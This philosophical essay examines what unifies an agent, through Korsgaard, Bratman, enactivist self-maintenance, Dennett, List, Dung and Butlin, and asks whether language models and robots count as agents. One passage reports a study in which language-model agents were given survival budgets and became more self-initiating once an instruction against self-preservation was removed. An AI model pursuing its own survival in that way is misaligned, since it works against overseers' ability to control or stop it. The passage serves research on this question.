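*Self-constitution* has a more direct argument. Suppose a person wants to do two incompatible things and has a principle that favours the first. If she regarded the principle as a third force that happened to tip the balance, she would still be a spectator. To regard the choice as hers, she has to identify with the principle. Korsgaard says that someone who has no principles that apply beyond the present case, and who identifies with each impulse as it comes, is only "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated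 impulses", so there is nobody to be the agent. Acting on a principle also ties a person to other occasions, because she has to regard the same act as worth doing for the same end whenever the circumstances are relevantly similar.

*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, objects that a person can step back from a principle and see it as an outside force, just as she can with a desire. If stepping back shows that she isn't identified with the desire, it also shows that she isn't identified with the principle. The notice borrows Frankfurt's case of a mother who concludes that the reasons favour giving her child up for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she keeps the child because she can't bear to do otherwise, though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She wants this desire to move her now, but she may have no view about what other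 mothers should do, or what she should do with another child.

This is a powerful counterexample, since few actions seem more fully a person's own. Korsgaard could reply that the mother acts on an unspoken principle about what she can live with. But if any deep and lasting concern counts as a principle, the requirement becomes much easier to meet, and a dog that always guards the same child might meet it too.

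### Bad actions and Jeremy's afternoon

The comparison with a city also seems to prove too much, because unjust people do plenty of things. In Plato, the well-ordered soul is the just soul, so an unjust person would be in a state of civil war and couldn't act at all.

Korsgaard answers by comparing a bad action to a bad house. A house is a habitable shelter, and one with a leaking roof is defective but still a house, until it falls too far short. A bad action is likewise a defective action. She finds the intermediate cases in Plato's inferior constitutions. Someone who lives for honour may be unable to surrender even when that would be best for the city he is defending. A person ruled by prudence and money suppresses his other desires, and may lose control if the temptation becomes strong enough. Someone who gives every desire its turn remains unified only as long as his desires happen to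 agree.

Korsgaard's example of the last type is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless, so he goes for a walk. A title in a bookshop attracts him, but before he reaches the book he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he leaves before the beer arrives, and by the time he gets home his head hurts too much for him to study. He has hardly had a walk, and he has no book, no beer and no preparation for the exam. Korsgaard admits that his impulses needn't have undone each other like this, but she objects that he could do nothing to prevent it.

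But Jeremy does act. He walks, turns down a beer and goes home, and at each moment he is the author of what he is doing, even though he achieves nothing over the afternoon. His case, like that of the robot that guesses its route, better supports the claim that disunity makes an agent a poor one than the claim that it rules out agency.

Tyranny, Plato's worst constitution, raises a different problem. The tyrannical person is unified because he has organised everything around one obsession. Korsgaard concedes in a footnote that the trouble with him is not that his unity depends on luck, and suggests that being unified in this way makes him lose his grip on reality. If so, unity alone does not make an action good.

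The critical notice also objects to the appeal to degrees. In the argument about principles, a person either has a principle of choice or is a heap of impulses, with nothing in between. The obsessive and the lover of honour both have principles, so Korsgaard needs a second, stronger idea of unity to show that they are less unified than the just person. The notice objects that she argues only implicitly that agents must aim at this stronger unity. The weaker idea is more useful for the integration requirement, because the stronger one would make morality part of the definition of an agent.

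Korsgaard allows that other animals act. Their instincts play the role that principles play in human beings, so an animal doesn't have to unify itself. People do, because they can step back from their impulses and ask whether to follow them. Small children are harder to place in this account. Plato thought that they have spirit but no reason, which would leave a two-year-old with impulses and the energy to act on them, but without the part of the soul that decides. She isn't governed entirely by instinct either. Korsgaard could most naturally say that the child acts as animals do and gradually comes to unify herself.

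### Bratman: Monday's decision and Friday's options

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) offers an explanation of how most people avoid afternoons like Jeremy's. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment, not just the strongest desire of the moment, and it is usually part of a larger plan. Plans are partial, because they settle an end and leave many of the means for later. They are also layered, with smaller plans inside larger ones. A person doesn't normally reopen a plan without a new reason, and she is under pressure to keep her plans consistent and to fill in the means in time.

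Suppose that on Monday Nadia decides to spend the weekend with her sister in another city, and to leave on Friday evening. She hasn't chosen a train, but the decision already limits what she has to think about:

- On Tuesday she looks for a ticket, because her plan requires one. Without the plan, the question would not arise.
- On Wednesday one colleague invites her to lunch on Friday and another invites her to dinner. The dinner clashes with her plan, so she declines without weighing it against her sister's company. The lunch doesn't clash, so she considers it on its merits.
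- On Friday she chooses between the trains at six and seven, but doesn't ask again whether to go.

A change of mood wouldn't make Nadia abandon her commitment, but she would reconsider it if her sister fell ill on Thursday. It would be foolish of her to keep it no matter what she learned.

Now take someone with the same desires and the same skill at working out means to ends, but no commitments. Each morning she finds the best plan for the weekend from scratch and takes the first step towards it. Suppose she is torn between her sister and the mountains, so that each is equally likely to appeal to her more on any given morning, whatever she wanted the day before. Each trip takes three preparations, one each on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. She can leave on Friday only if all three were for the same trip, and the chance of that is:

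2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

Three weeks out of four, she follows sensible plans for three days but can't go anywhere. Nadia may have the same changes of mood, but she is ready every Friday because she sticks to Monday's decision.

A clever planner could do better than this without commitments. She might notice that a ticket she already has makes the visit easier to complete, and switch less often. She might also predict her own moods and buy a nonrefundable ticket on Monday, but then she is managing her Friday self as she would an unreliable colleague. If her preferences never changed and thinking took no time or effort, she would reach the same answer every morning and have no use for commitments. Bratman's case therefore depends on our limited time, our changing moods, and other people's need to know what we are going to do, so it doesn't show that every possible agent needs plans.

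### Planning as a skill and planning as a bond

The two women would score the same on a test that gave them a goal and asked for the best way to reach it. Such a test measures planning as a skill, which belongs on a list of capacities with perception and memory. Bratman means by planning a relation between what a person decides at one time and what she does at another, and someone can have this relation without much of the skill. A man who misreads timetables and misses two trains, but keeps going until he reaches his sister's house, is more unified over the week than an expert planner who starts again every morning.

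In later papers, Bratman connects this with John Locke's idea that memory and similar psychological links make someone the same person over time. Plans add links of this kind. On Monday Nadia forms an intention about what she will do on Friday, and on Friday she carries it out. Bratman thinks that policies about one's own desires also help settle where a person stands. If the man in the quarrel had a settled policy of not treating resentment as a reason to hurt people, the policy would represent where he stands, and the resentment wouldn't. On this account, plans and policies join a person's decisions and actions at different times.

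The links also depend on some form of memory. A person who forgot Monday's decision by Friday would lose them, as would an AI system with no memory between sessions. But losing them doesn't seem to end agency. Henry Molaison, an American patient who could hardly form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still enjoyed doing crosswords. He couldn't have carried out a week's plan unaided, but filling in an answer was certainly his own action. Agency may require a person to keep an aim in mind long enough to finish a simple action, but that takes only seconds or minutes.

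Bratman can agree, because he distinguishes planning agents from creatures that merely act with a purpose. A cat waiting by a mouse hole and a toddler reaching for a cup both act, even if neither has a plan like Nadia's. Ally (2025) discusses the theory in *Action, Reason and Will* under the heading of human agency, which seems the right scope.

### Why be an agent?

Velleman and Korsgaard want their accounts of agency to explain both what an agent is and why the standards of practical reason have authority over us. On their view, anyone who acts is already trying to meet the standards that make something an action, just as anyone building a house is already trying to build something that keeps out the rain.

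Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, replies with an imaginary character, the shmagent. The shmagent concedes that he can't count as an agent unless he aims at unifying himself. But he doesn't care about being an agent, and is content to be something very similar that lacks this aim. The rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play chess. Similarly, Enoch argues, what is essential to agency can't give us reasons unless we already have a reason to be agents.

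Korsgaard can answer with the claim that begins *Self-constitution*, that we have no choice but to act. Even choosing not to act is a kind of action. Her defenders add that the shmagent is still an agent, because he is deliberating when he asks his question. These arguments show that agency is hard to escape, but Enoch doesn't think this gives its standards any authority. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day, for example, may still see no reason to win.

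In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman replied that, on his theory, something counts as a reason only in relation to the aim of making sense of oneself. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent therefore relies on that aim, and without it there would be no standard for a correct answer. The reply is consistent, but it seems circular and will not persuade a critic who rejects Velleman's theory of reasons. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection because both sides mistake the source of the standards' authority. He considers the debate about circularity irrelevant because, on his view, that authority doesn't depend on whether agency can justify itself.

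A defender of Korsgaard and Velleman can also deny that we need a reason to be agents. A woman who became a mother by accident may have had no reason to become one, but she still has reasons to feed her child. Similarly, being an agent could give someone reasons even if he had no reason to be one. This seems the most promising reply, though Korsgaard and Velleman must still show that agency gives us the reasons they claim.

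The integration requirement can survive even if Enoch is right that we need a further reason to be agents, because it only defines what an agent is. His shmagent grants, for the sake of argument, that agents must aim at unity. But Enoch's objection does raise a doubt about how much the word "agent" matters. If something could keep its promises, look after its friends and finish its projects without aiming to unify itself, most people would want to call it an agent and would suspect that the definition was too narrow. Korsgaard would deny that such a being is possible. She would expect it to end up like Jeremy, who follows one impulse after another and finishes nothing.

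## Integration as self-maintenance

Korsgaard's idea that a person constitutes herself by acting is partly a metaphor, since her body exists before she starts to deliberate. A bacterium constitutes itself more literally. It makes its own enzymes and the membrane that contains them, and because these parts keep breaking down, it disintegrates if it stops replacing them. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that agency starts with this kind of self-maintenance. On their view, an agent's capacities belong together because they all help maintain the same system.

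The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called self-producing systems autopoietic. Their work inspired enactivism, an approach that explains perception and thought through a living body's activity in its surroundings. Within this tradition, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in *Defining Agency* (2009) that three conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

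### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues think that an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to do it. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows only that some agents must mark themselves off, not that all of them must.

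Their criterion for what belongs to a system is more useful. A process belongs if it depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. Sunlight sustains a plant but doesn't depend on it, so it belongs to the plant's environment. The criterion would also settle where the delivery robot ends, but it implies that even the fully connected robot is not an individual in this sense. The robot's camera and planner exchange information, but neither keeps the other working, and an engineer could leave the planner on a shelf for a year without harming it.

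The asymmetry condition requires an agent to be the active source of its exchanges with the environment. Knowing where the energy comes from isn't enough to identify that source. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, points out that a whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and can set millions of people moving to another country, while pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. But a tiny signal can also set off a bomb, and a gliding bird acts even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of influence aren't enough either, because a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move through the air in much the same way.

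Barandiaran and colleagues appeal instead to modulation. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions under which they interact:

d*S*/d*t* = F*Q*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = G*Q*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = H*T*(*S*), where *p* is among the conditions in *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical because the change in each side depends on both. In the third, the system's state changes one of the conditions, *p*, over an interval *T*. For example, the rock holds the diver up until she tenses her legs and jumps, after which she is in free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable. This is awkward for them because the asymmetry then depends partly on the observer, whom they wanted to do without.

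Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a living thing can fail, because its parts run down unless its activity sustains them. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, whether or not anyone is observing it. In the full definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchange with the environment according to norms that its own conditions of viability establish. "Adaptively" means that the regulation helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

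### A bacterium, a thermostat and a tremor

The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions for agency to it. The bacterium is an individual because its metabolism produces both its internal chemistry and the membrane around it. The same metabolism makes sugar good for it and poisons bad, which gives it norms. It also regulates its exposure to both. It swims by rotating filaments called flagella, and by changing how often they reverse direction, it tends to end up where there is more sugar. It doesn't need a map to do this, and Barandiaran and colleagues note that it can register only changes in concentration, not its own movement through space.

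A thermostat fails the first condition because its thermometer and switch don't sustain each other, and both would last for years unused. It does alter the flow of heat into the room, so it arguably meets a weak version of the asymmetry condition. But the householder sets the target, and a cold room is no worse for the thermostat than a warm one. A device also doesn't qualify as an agent just because it protects its own parts. Some boilers switch on in freezing weather to keep their own pipes from bursting, but in a mild winter the pipes would survive with the boiler off, whereas an active bacterium has to replace its parts in any weather.

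A candle flame is more like the bacterium, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, asks why we don't count flames and hurricanes as agents, and draws on Di Paolo's distinction between merely producing oneself and being adaptive. A flame keeps itself going while conditions are right, but it can't do anything to improve its situation when the wax runs low.

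Barandiaran and colleagues give these verdicts on five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the exchange serve its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

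The person with the tremor is still an agent when she picks up a cup. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency relative to a particular exchange with the environment, so their definition covers both of Wong's problems: whether something can act at all and whether a given movement is its action.

The knee reflex is a more difficult case. It serves a person by helping to keep her upright, but a circuit in her spinal cord produces it largely by itself. Barandiaran and colleagues list reflexes among their unsolved problems, though they do hold that the agent as a whole must drive its exchanges with the environment, rather than be driven by separate modules. For the same reason, they specify that the bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism. If a receptor steered the bacterium the same way whether it was starving or full, its swimming would be as isolated as the reflex.

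They also rule out regulation by a central controller, arguing that a subsystem with a fixed norm, independent of the agent's current state, would act on the rest like an external constraint. This seems to contradict Bianchi's appeal to the executive system, but it excludes only a controller that does not respond to the rest of the system. An executive system that responds to hunger, fatigue and fear would not be an external constraint in this sense.

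### Why a language model fails

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, can easily count a language model as an agent. Someone who reads that it will rain and knows what umbrellas are for concludes that she should take one, and a language model can make the same inference. They object that the functionalist view makes agency too easy to attribute, because a system's outputs are not automatically actions.

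On their analysis, a language model fails the individuality condition because people and equipment keep it in existence, and nothing it writes does. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the network of mathematical operations that transforms that text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

The model fails the normativity condition because its training reduces a measure of error that people chose, and because bad answers don't put it at risk of falling apart. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that in much of AI, people specify the criteria of success in advance. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a language model can often find its mistakes when asked but doesn't notice them unprompted. This evidence is weak, since they also describe newer reasoning models with built-in self-evaluation. But their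 main argument doesn't depend on it, because a model that corrects itself may still be applying a standard it got from training.

A language model only partly fails the asymmetry requirement. A prompt starts the model off, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to rolling down a fixed path. But each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model also reshapes the path. Programs that give it memory and tools increase this effect.

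They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. In their terms, a person who summarises a report performs an action, while a machine that does so performs an operation. The model's outputs are structured like purposeful work because it learned from texts that people wrote for purposes. Users can have a genuine experience of conversation with it, but they supply part of it themselves, as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend.

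According to Facal, Barandiaran suggested at the 2026 symposium that contemporary AI may be better understood as intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes such systems in the opposite way, as agency without intelligence. Floridi requires only that an agent can do things without outside control. The two could therefore agree about everything a language model can do and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

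### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

A functionalist can ask why the origin of a goal should matter if the goal guides behavior in the same way. Suppose a program keeps a hospital stocked with medicines. It orders supplies in time, compares prices, and finds another supplier when a delivery fails. A pharmacist would do the same. The program got its goal from a programmer, but that seems an arbitrary reason to deny that it acts.

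At the symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that AI systems interact with their environment and adapt to it, but that their goals are still assigned from outside, while agency in the philosophical sense involves pursuing one's own ends. On the other side, Jeff Sebo warned against applying stricter standards to AI than to humans, whose biology and upbringing also shape them. His warning is fair, since the bacterium did not choose its need for sugar either.

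Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that their condition can depend on what a goal means for the system that has it now, rather than on the goal's history. A bacterium that a chemist assembled from scratch would need sugar as much as any other bacterium and would have the same norm. They also allow that a person can adopt norms from society, provided that she internalises them and that success or failure has some effect on her. The stock program carries on as before if the medicines run out, so its goal doesn't play quite the same role as the bacterium's.

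The functionalist can accept this difference but deny that agency depends on it. An accountant who loses nothing if a charity's books don't balance may still spend an evening balancing them. Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that she has more to maintain than her body. On their account, a person is also a network of habits that sustain themselves through use, and her goals ultimately rest on preserving that identity. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write a good paper. The accountant, too, may be maintaining herself as someone who does careful work.

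This answer covers much of human life, but not all of it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends certainly acts, but his act destroys him. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that his norms come from a network of commitments that normally sustains itself, and that he can follow them even when doing so destroys the network. That is plausible, but they would have to relax their definition, which requires an agent's regulation to help maintain the agent.

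### Robots that look after themselves

Some robot vacuum cleaners return to a charging dock when their batteries are low. One that also had spare parts and an arm to fit them would seem to maintain itself. If that is enough for agency, an engineer can build an agent very easily.

Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that instructing a robot to keep its battery above 20% is enough for agency. They say that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside is not a model of agency, and this instruction is such a norm. The robot's parts also don't need one another to stay intact, so it can sit with a flat battery for a month and then resume work once recharged. The contrast with life isn't absolute, because laboratories can freeze bacteria and revive them years later. But an active bacterium, unlike the robot, has to rebuild itself constantly.

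A machine that actually produced its own parts, and would decay if it stopped, could meet the self-maintenance requirement. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk similarly suggests that an artificial autonomous system would function just like an organism without being biologically alive. He also argues that groups and human-machine systems can already meet the conditions through their living members. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), some enactivists are stricter and tie autonomy to metabolism itself, while others accept synthetic forms of self-maintenance.

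In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried a software version of the cheap robot. They gave six agents built on language models a budget to serve as a metabolism and ran them on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each call to a model used some of the budget, and the researchers treated running out as death. No agent earned enough to outlast its starting balance of $600, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In June, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, the first income any of them had earned on its own.

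The allowance doesn't prove that the agents had no stake in surviving, since patients who need a doctor to keep them alive still have one. It matters more that an agent's files could have survived after its budget ran out, and that running out counted as death only because the researchers had made that rule. The agents did have one feature of a self-producing system, which is that their activity helped to produce their next state. They rewrote text files about who they were and how to act, and the program fed these files back to them each time they woke. Masumori and colleagues call this a limited loop and claim neither autopoiesis nor the closed organisation that autonomy requires.

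The original instructions told the agents not to pursue self-preservation. When Masumori and colleagues removed this rule and told the agents that they were artificial life, self-initiated activity rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this activity emerged on its own and how much the new wording encouraged. They also found that a language model that competently solves an assigned problem is much worse at finding and solving problems that affect its own survival.

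### Acting on life support

When a woman on a ventilator dictates a letter, she is plainly the one acting, even though she would soon die without the machine and the nurses. This is consistent with Barandiaran and Almendros's remark that someone in a nurse's care is a patient and not an agent. The remark concerns the care, which serves the patient's norms without being her own doing, like the mother cat's warmth in the case of the kitten. Dictating the letter is a different exchange with the world, and she is its active source.

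Her dependence on the ventilator also doesn't stop her from being an individual. Every living thing depends on something outside itself, and her cells still use the oxygen to rebuild themselves. Her projects and habits also set standards for the letter, and she can maintain those projects and habits even if she cannot breathe unaided.

The definition is harder to defend in a more extreme case, where a machine maintains each cell of her body separately and stops her habits from fading, but otherwise leaves her thoughts and movements alone. None of her processes would then run down without the others. By the strict definition, she would stop being an agent when someone switched the machine on, even if she was halfway through a sentence and went on to finish it as she had planned. This is very hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt that acting requires self-maintenance. Barandiaran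 and colleagues present their definition as open to revision, so they could weaken the condition, but they would then need another way to say what makes her an individual.

### Having a stake and being joined up

The parts of a self-maintaining system need one another to exist, but the integration objection was about whether what one capacity registers can guide what another does. A system can have either kind of connection without the other. TJ's two hemispheres depend on the same heart and lungs and help keep the same body alive, yet she couldn't name an object in her left hand. The connected delivery robot's modules share information but don't need one another to exist.

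The three conditions therefore mainly add the requirement that an agent have a stake in the outcome. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent must "benefit" or "suffer" from its actions in a way that matters for its continued activity. Someone could accept this and still count a creature with badly connected capacities as an agent, as long as it had something to lose. The requirement that an agent act as a whole does concern how its capacities are joined, but Barandiaran and colleagues describe it as only implicit in their definition. They also leave open how a system can respond to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole.

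A stake can still help explain why capacities become integrated. An animal that sees a predator but can't use what it sees to escape is unlikely to live long, so natural selection favours animals that can use sight to guide their movement. If a cable comes loose inside the delivery robot, the robot takes parcels to the wrong rooms but is itself no worse off, and someone else has to repair the connection.

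## Accounts of agency without an integration condition

Daniel Dennett made a kind of predictability the mark of an agent. People who work near a delivery robot, for example, can predict which door it will take, but they lose this ability if a cable comes loose inside it. Dennett set no condition on how a system's capacities are joined, and neither do several philosophers who have since written about AI. Their accounts are the main alternatives to the integration requirement, unless they assume integration without mentioning it.

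### Predicting what a system ought to do

Dennett called his method the intentional stance. An observer using it treats a system as rational and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and what it can perceive. She then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. A driver uses this method when she sees a pedestrian look at her car and expects him to wait at the kerb. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition, on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. A rock isn't one, because saying that it wants to stay where it is doesn't help predict what it will do.

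Suppose an observer knows everything that the delivery robot's camera and memory have registered. She assumes that the robot believes all of it and wants to deliver the parcel, so she predicts that it will take the one route that will succeed. She is right exactly when the robot succeeds, which is every time if its parts are connected, but no more often than chance if the planner receives nothing and picks a route at random. If a disconnected robot took the same route every day, she could predict the route from its habits, but knowing what its camera had registered wouldn't help. In this example, robots with better connected parts do better on Dennett's test, even though the test doesn't explicitly require the parts to be connected.

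A recent version of Dennett's view helps to explain why. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) treats attributing features such as memory to a system as a kind of compression, which an observer chooses because it predicts well in a particular context. A short description of what the system wants and knows can replace a long record of its inputs and outputs, but it saves effort only if it works in many situations. If the system's parts all worked independently, the observer would need a separate description of each and would save very little.

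Shea observes that some accounts of goals already require coherence, and Dennett's therefore seems to be one of them. But it requires only that behaviour be coherent enough to predict. David Lewis's two maps of Princeton contradicted each other, but a friend who knew about both could still predict where he would point. The robot whose engineer reads the camera's output and types it into the planner would also meet this requirement, because it is as predictable as the robot with a working cable. Dennett could say that the predictable system then includes the engineer. So he does assume some integration, but it doesn't have to come from inside the machine.

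### When no other explanation will do

Many philosophers dislike a definition that makes agency depend on what an observer finds useful. List keeps Dennett's test but treats it as evidence of agency rather than as a definition of it. List thinks that if we can explain a system well by its beliefs and desires, that is evidence that it really is an agent, just as the success of explanations that appeal to gravity is evidence that gravity exists. The evidence is especially good when we can't do without the explanation.

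This makes the test harder to pass. Dennett was willing to describe a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold. List replies that we can explain a thermostat more simply in mechanical terms, so we don't need to treat it as choosing anything. He says the same about a chess computer, which we can describe as following a fixed rule that takes it from each position to the next. But he admits in a footnote that we may not have eliminated the idea of choice if we can state the rule only by mentioning the function that the computer uses to score its moves. The case is clearer with people, since nobody could explain people's votes by listing what their neurons are doing.

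List's topic is free will, which he thinks requires agency, alternative possibilities, and control over one's actions. He doesn't try to settle whether any current AI system has free will, but he thinks we have good reasons to view many of them as agents. He considers the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which suggests that it has no stable states that work as beliefs. He replies, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that this is largely an empirical question. He also cites a 2023 study by the AI researchers Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time. These representations were robust to changes in the prompt and unified across different types of things, such as cities and landmarks.

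This reply relies on integration. If a model represented the positions of cities and landmarks in unrelated ways, and could never use the two together, we would have less reason to say it had beliefs about geography. List's condition on control relies on integration too. On his account, an intention controls an action if the person wouldn't have acted without the intention, and would still have acted in similar circumstances if they had it. Nothing the disconnected robot's camera registers makes this kind of difference, because the robot's route doesn't depend on which door is open.

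List could answer that he is only asking which explanations we need, but the lack of a workable mechanical explanation doesn't mean that an explanation by beliefs and goals will work. Nobody can explain a storm molecule by molecule, and we still don't explain it by what the storm believes. If an engineer connected a thousand modules that constantly undid each other's work, a mechanical explanation might be impossible in practice, but an explanation by beliefs and goals would also fail, because it can succeed only if the modules work together to some extent.

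List also says that agency belongs to an AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person is the agent and not her brain. That seems right, but it leaves open which programs and devices make up a single system.

### Two robots with the same profile

Dung uses Dennett's test only for the most basic form of goal-directedness, the first of his five dimensions. The table sets out the dimensions.

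| Dimension | Where it starts | What a high score takes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations and maintaining them despite disturbances | Calculating the value of each action from its likely outcomes and how good they would be |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt | Relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Controlling a real or virtual environment while a human supervises | Changing the physical world without human help |
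| Planning | Having learned that an outcome can be valuable because of what it leads to | Making coherent plans over long periods |
| Acting for reasons | Having beliefs that can combine with each other and with different motives | Reflecting on one's reasons and endorsing or rejecting them |

A profile can be very uneven. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score highly on every dimension except efficacy. Dung denies even minimal autonomy to a chatbot that waits for a prompt, whereas List compares such systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. Dung thinks nothing counts as an agent without some goal-directedness, because a robot that moved at random could start moving by itself and affect the world without being an agent. But he holds that the other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another.

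This independence means that a system could be good at planning and good at changing the world even if its plans were unrelated to the changes. For example, two hospital cleaning robots might each write an excellent cleaning schedule for the next six months. Each also starts its own rounds, has learned the layout of the building, sweeps without help, and cleans up after spills. Neither can reflect on its reasons. The only difference is that one robot follows its schedule, while the other prints the schedule for the staff and then sweeps whatever dirt is nearest. If we test each ability separately, the two robots get the same profile, but planning guides action only in the first.

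Whether Dung can tell the robots apart depends on how he measures planning. He suggests looking at a system's algorithm, its training, or whether its behaviour serves its goals over long periods, even when this means sacrificing less important short-term goals. The robots' planners could have the same algorithm and training, so only their behaviour would distinguish them. For example, the robot that sweeps the nearest dirt might run down its battery in an empty corridor the night before the operating theatre is due for cleaning.

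Dung's account probably already requires a system's plans to affect what it does, since he describes the other dimensions as further abilities for pursuing a system's goals. If so, the robot that ignores its schedule gets a lower score.

Dung's requirements for belief also separate the robots. Following the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, he holds that beliefs must be able to combine with one another and with different motives. The information in the second robot's schedule never combines with whatever makes it sweep. So Dung can tell the robots apart, but only with tests that measure how their abilities work together.

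In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer a similar profile to help people govern AI. Its dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They don't require an agent to have mental states like a human's, so they can't rely on Dung's account of belief to bring in integration. Leaving out integration matters more for general systems, because a system that works in many areas has more opportunities to undo in one area what it achieved in another. A regulator could learn from a profile that an assistant books travel and manages a budget, but not whether it checks the budget before it books.

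### How a reinforcement learner joins value and action

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action. On this theory, a bird acts when it eats red pellets if it has learned to eat them whenever its visual system is in a certain state, and has learned this partly because that state correlates with red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions but, like a heart, performs a function without pursuing a goal. AlexNet has learned to answer "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas.

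Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. In training, it receives a picture, gives an answer, and is then shown the correct one. Its answer has no effect on the next picture. In reinforcement learning, a program instead receives a description of its current state, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward and a new state that depends partly on the action. Nobody tells it which action was correct. To do well, it must learn which actions lead to states where it can get more reward later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He holds that something is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to at least some inputs because of a process that involves learning and has this sensitivity.

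One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if the program takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the program adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error:

*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount on future reward, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state.

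For example, suppose a program can either take a coin worth 2, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing. Behind the door is a lever worth 10, and pulling it also ends the game. The program uses a γ of 0.9, starts all its estimates at 0, and corrects each one by half of its error.

| Trips through the door | Estimate for opening the door | Estimate for pulling the lever |
|---|---|---|
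| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The estimate for the coin never goes above 2, so after two trips the program ranks the door above the coin, even though opening the door has never earned anything. A single estimate now connects the state the program was in, what it did there, and what it got later.

Other programs store this information separately. R-Max, which Butlin describes, has one table of the states to expect after each action and another of the rewards to expect in each state. To choose an action, it looks ahead a fixed number of steps, adds up the rewards along every possible sequence of actions, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. Neither table could guide its choice alone. If someone changes the reward table to show that the lever is worthless, R-Max immediately stops opening the door. A Q-learner keeps opening the door until it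 has pulled the lever often enough for its estimates to fall.

Psychologists use the same difference to study animals. In experiments that Dung cites, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. Back at the lever, these rats pressed it less than the others did. The lever no longer delivered pellets, so the rats could not have learned to press less from the pellets it produced. They must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever produced pellets, and that the pellets were bad. The experiments therefore tested integration, although Adams and Dickinson were studying goal-directed behaviour.

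Butlin doesn't list integration as a condition, but his account requires it. He says that selective learning and instrumental value must be "combined in the right way". He also imagines a chatbot that can predict how a user will respond to each possible message. He says it could act for the sake of later effects only if it could also evaluate those responses and combine the two abilities when choosing what to write.

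This is the weak kind of integration that the connected delivery robot has. These programs need to do almost nothing to keep their goals consistent, because whoever writes the reward function has already decided how much a coin is worth compared with a lever. An animal that needs food, rest and safety has no engineer to weigh those needs for it, so it is more exposed to Shea's problem of shifting priorities.

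### The past of a program

Butlin also thinks it matters how the parts came to be joined. Suppose an engineer records what a trained reinforcement learner does in every state, then trains an AlexNet-style program to copy it. The copy behaves the same way, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training never depended on the consequences of its outputs. An observer could predict the two programs equally well, so Dennett would have to treat them alike.

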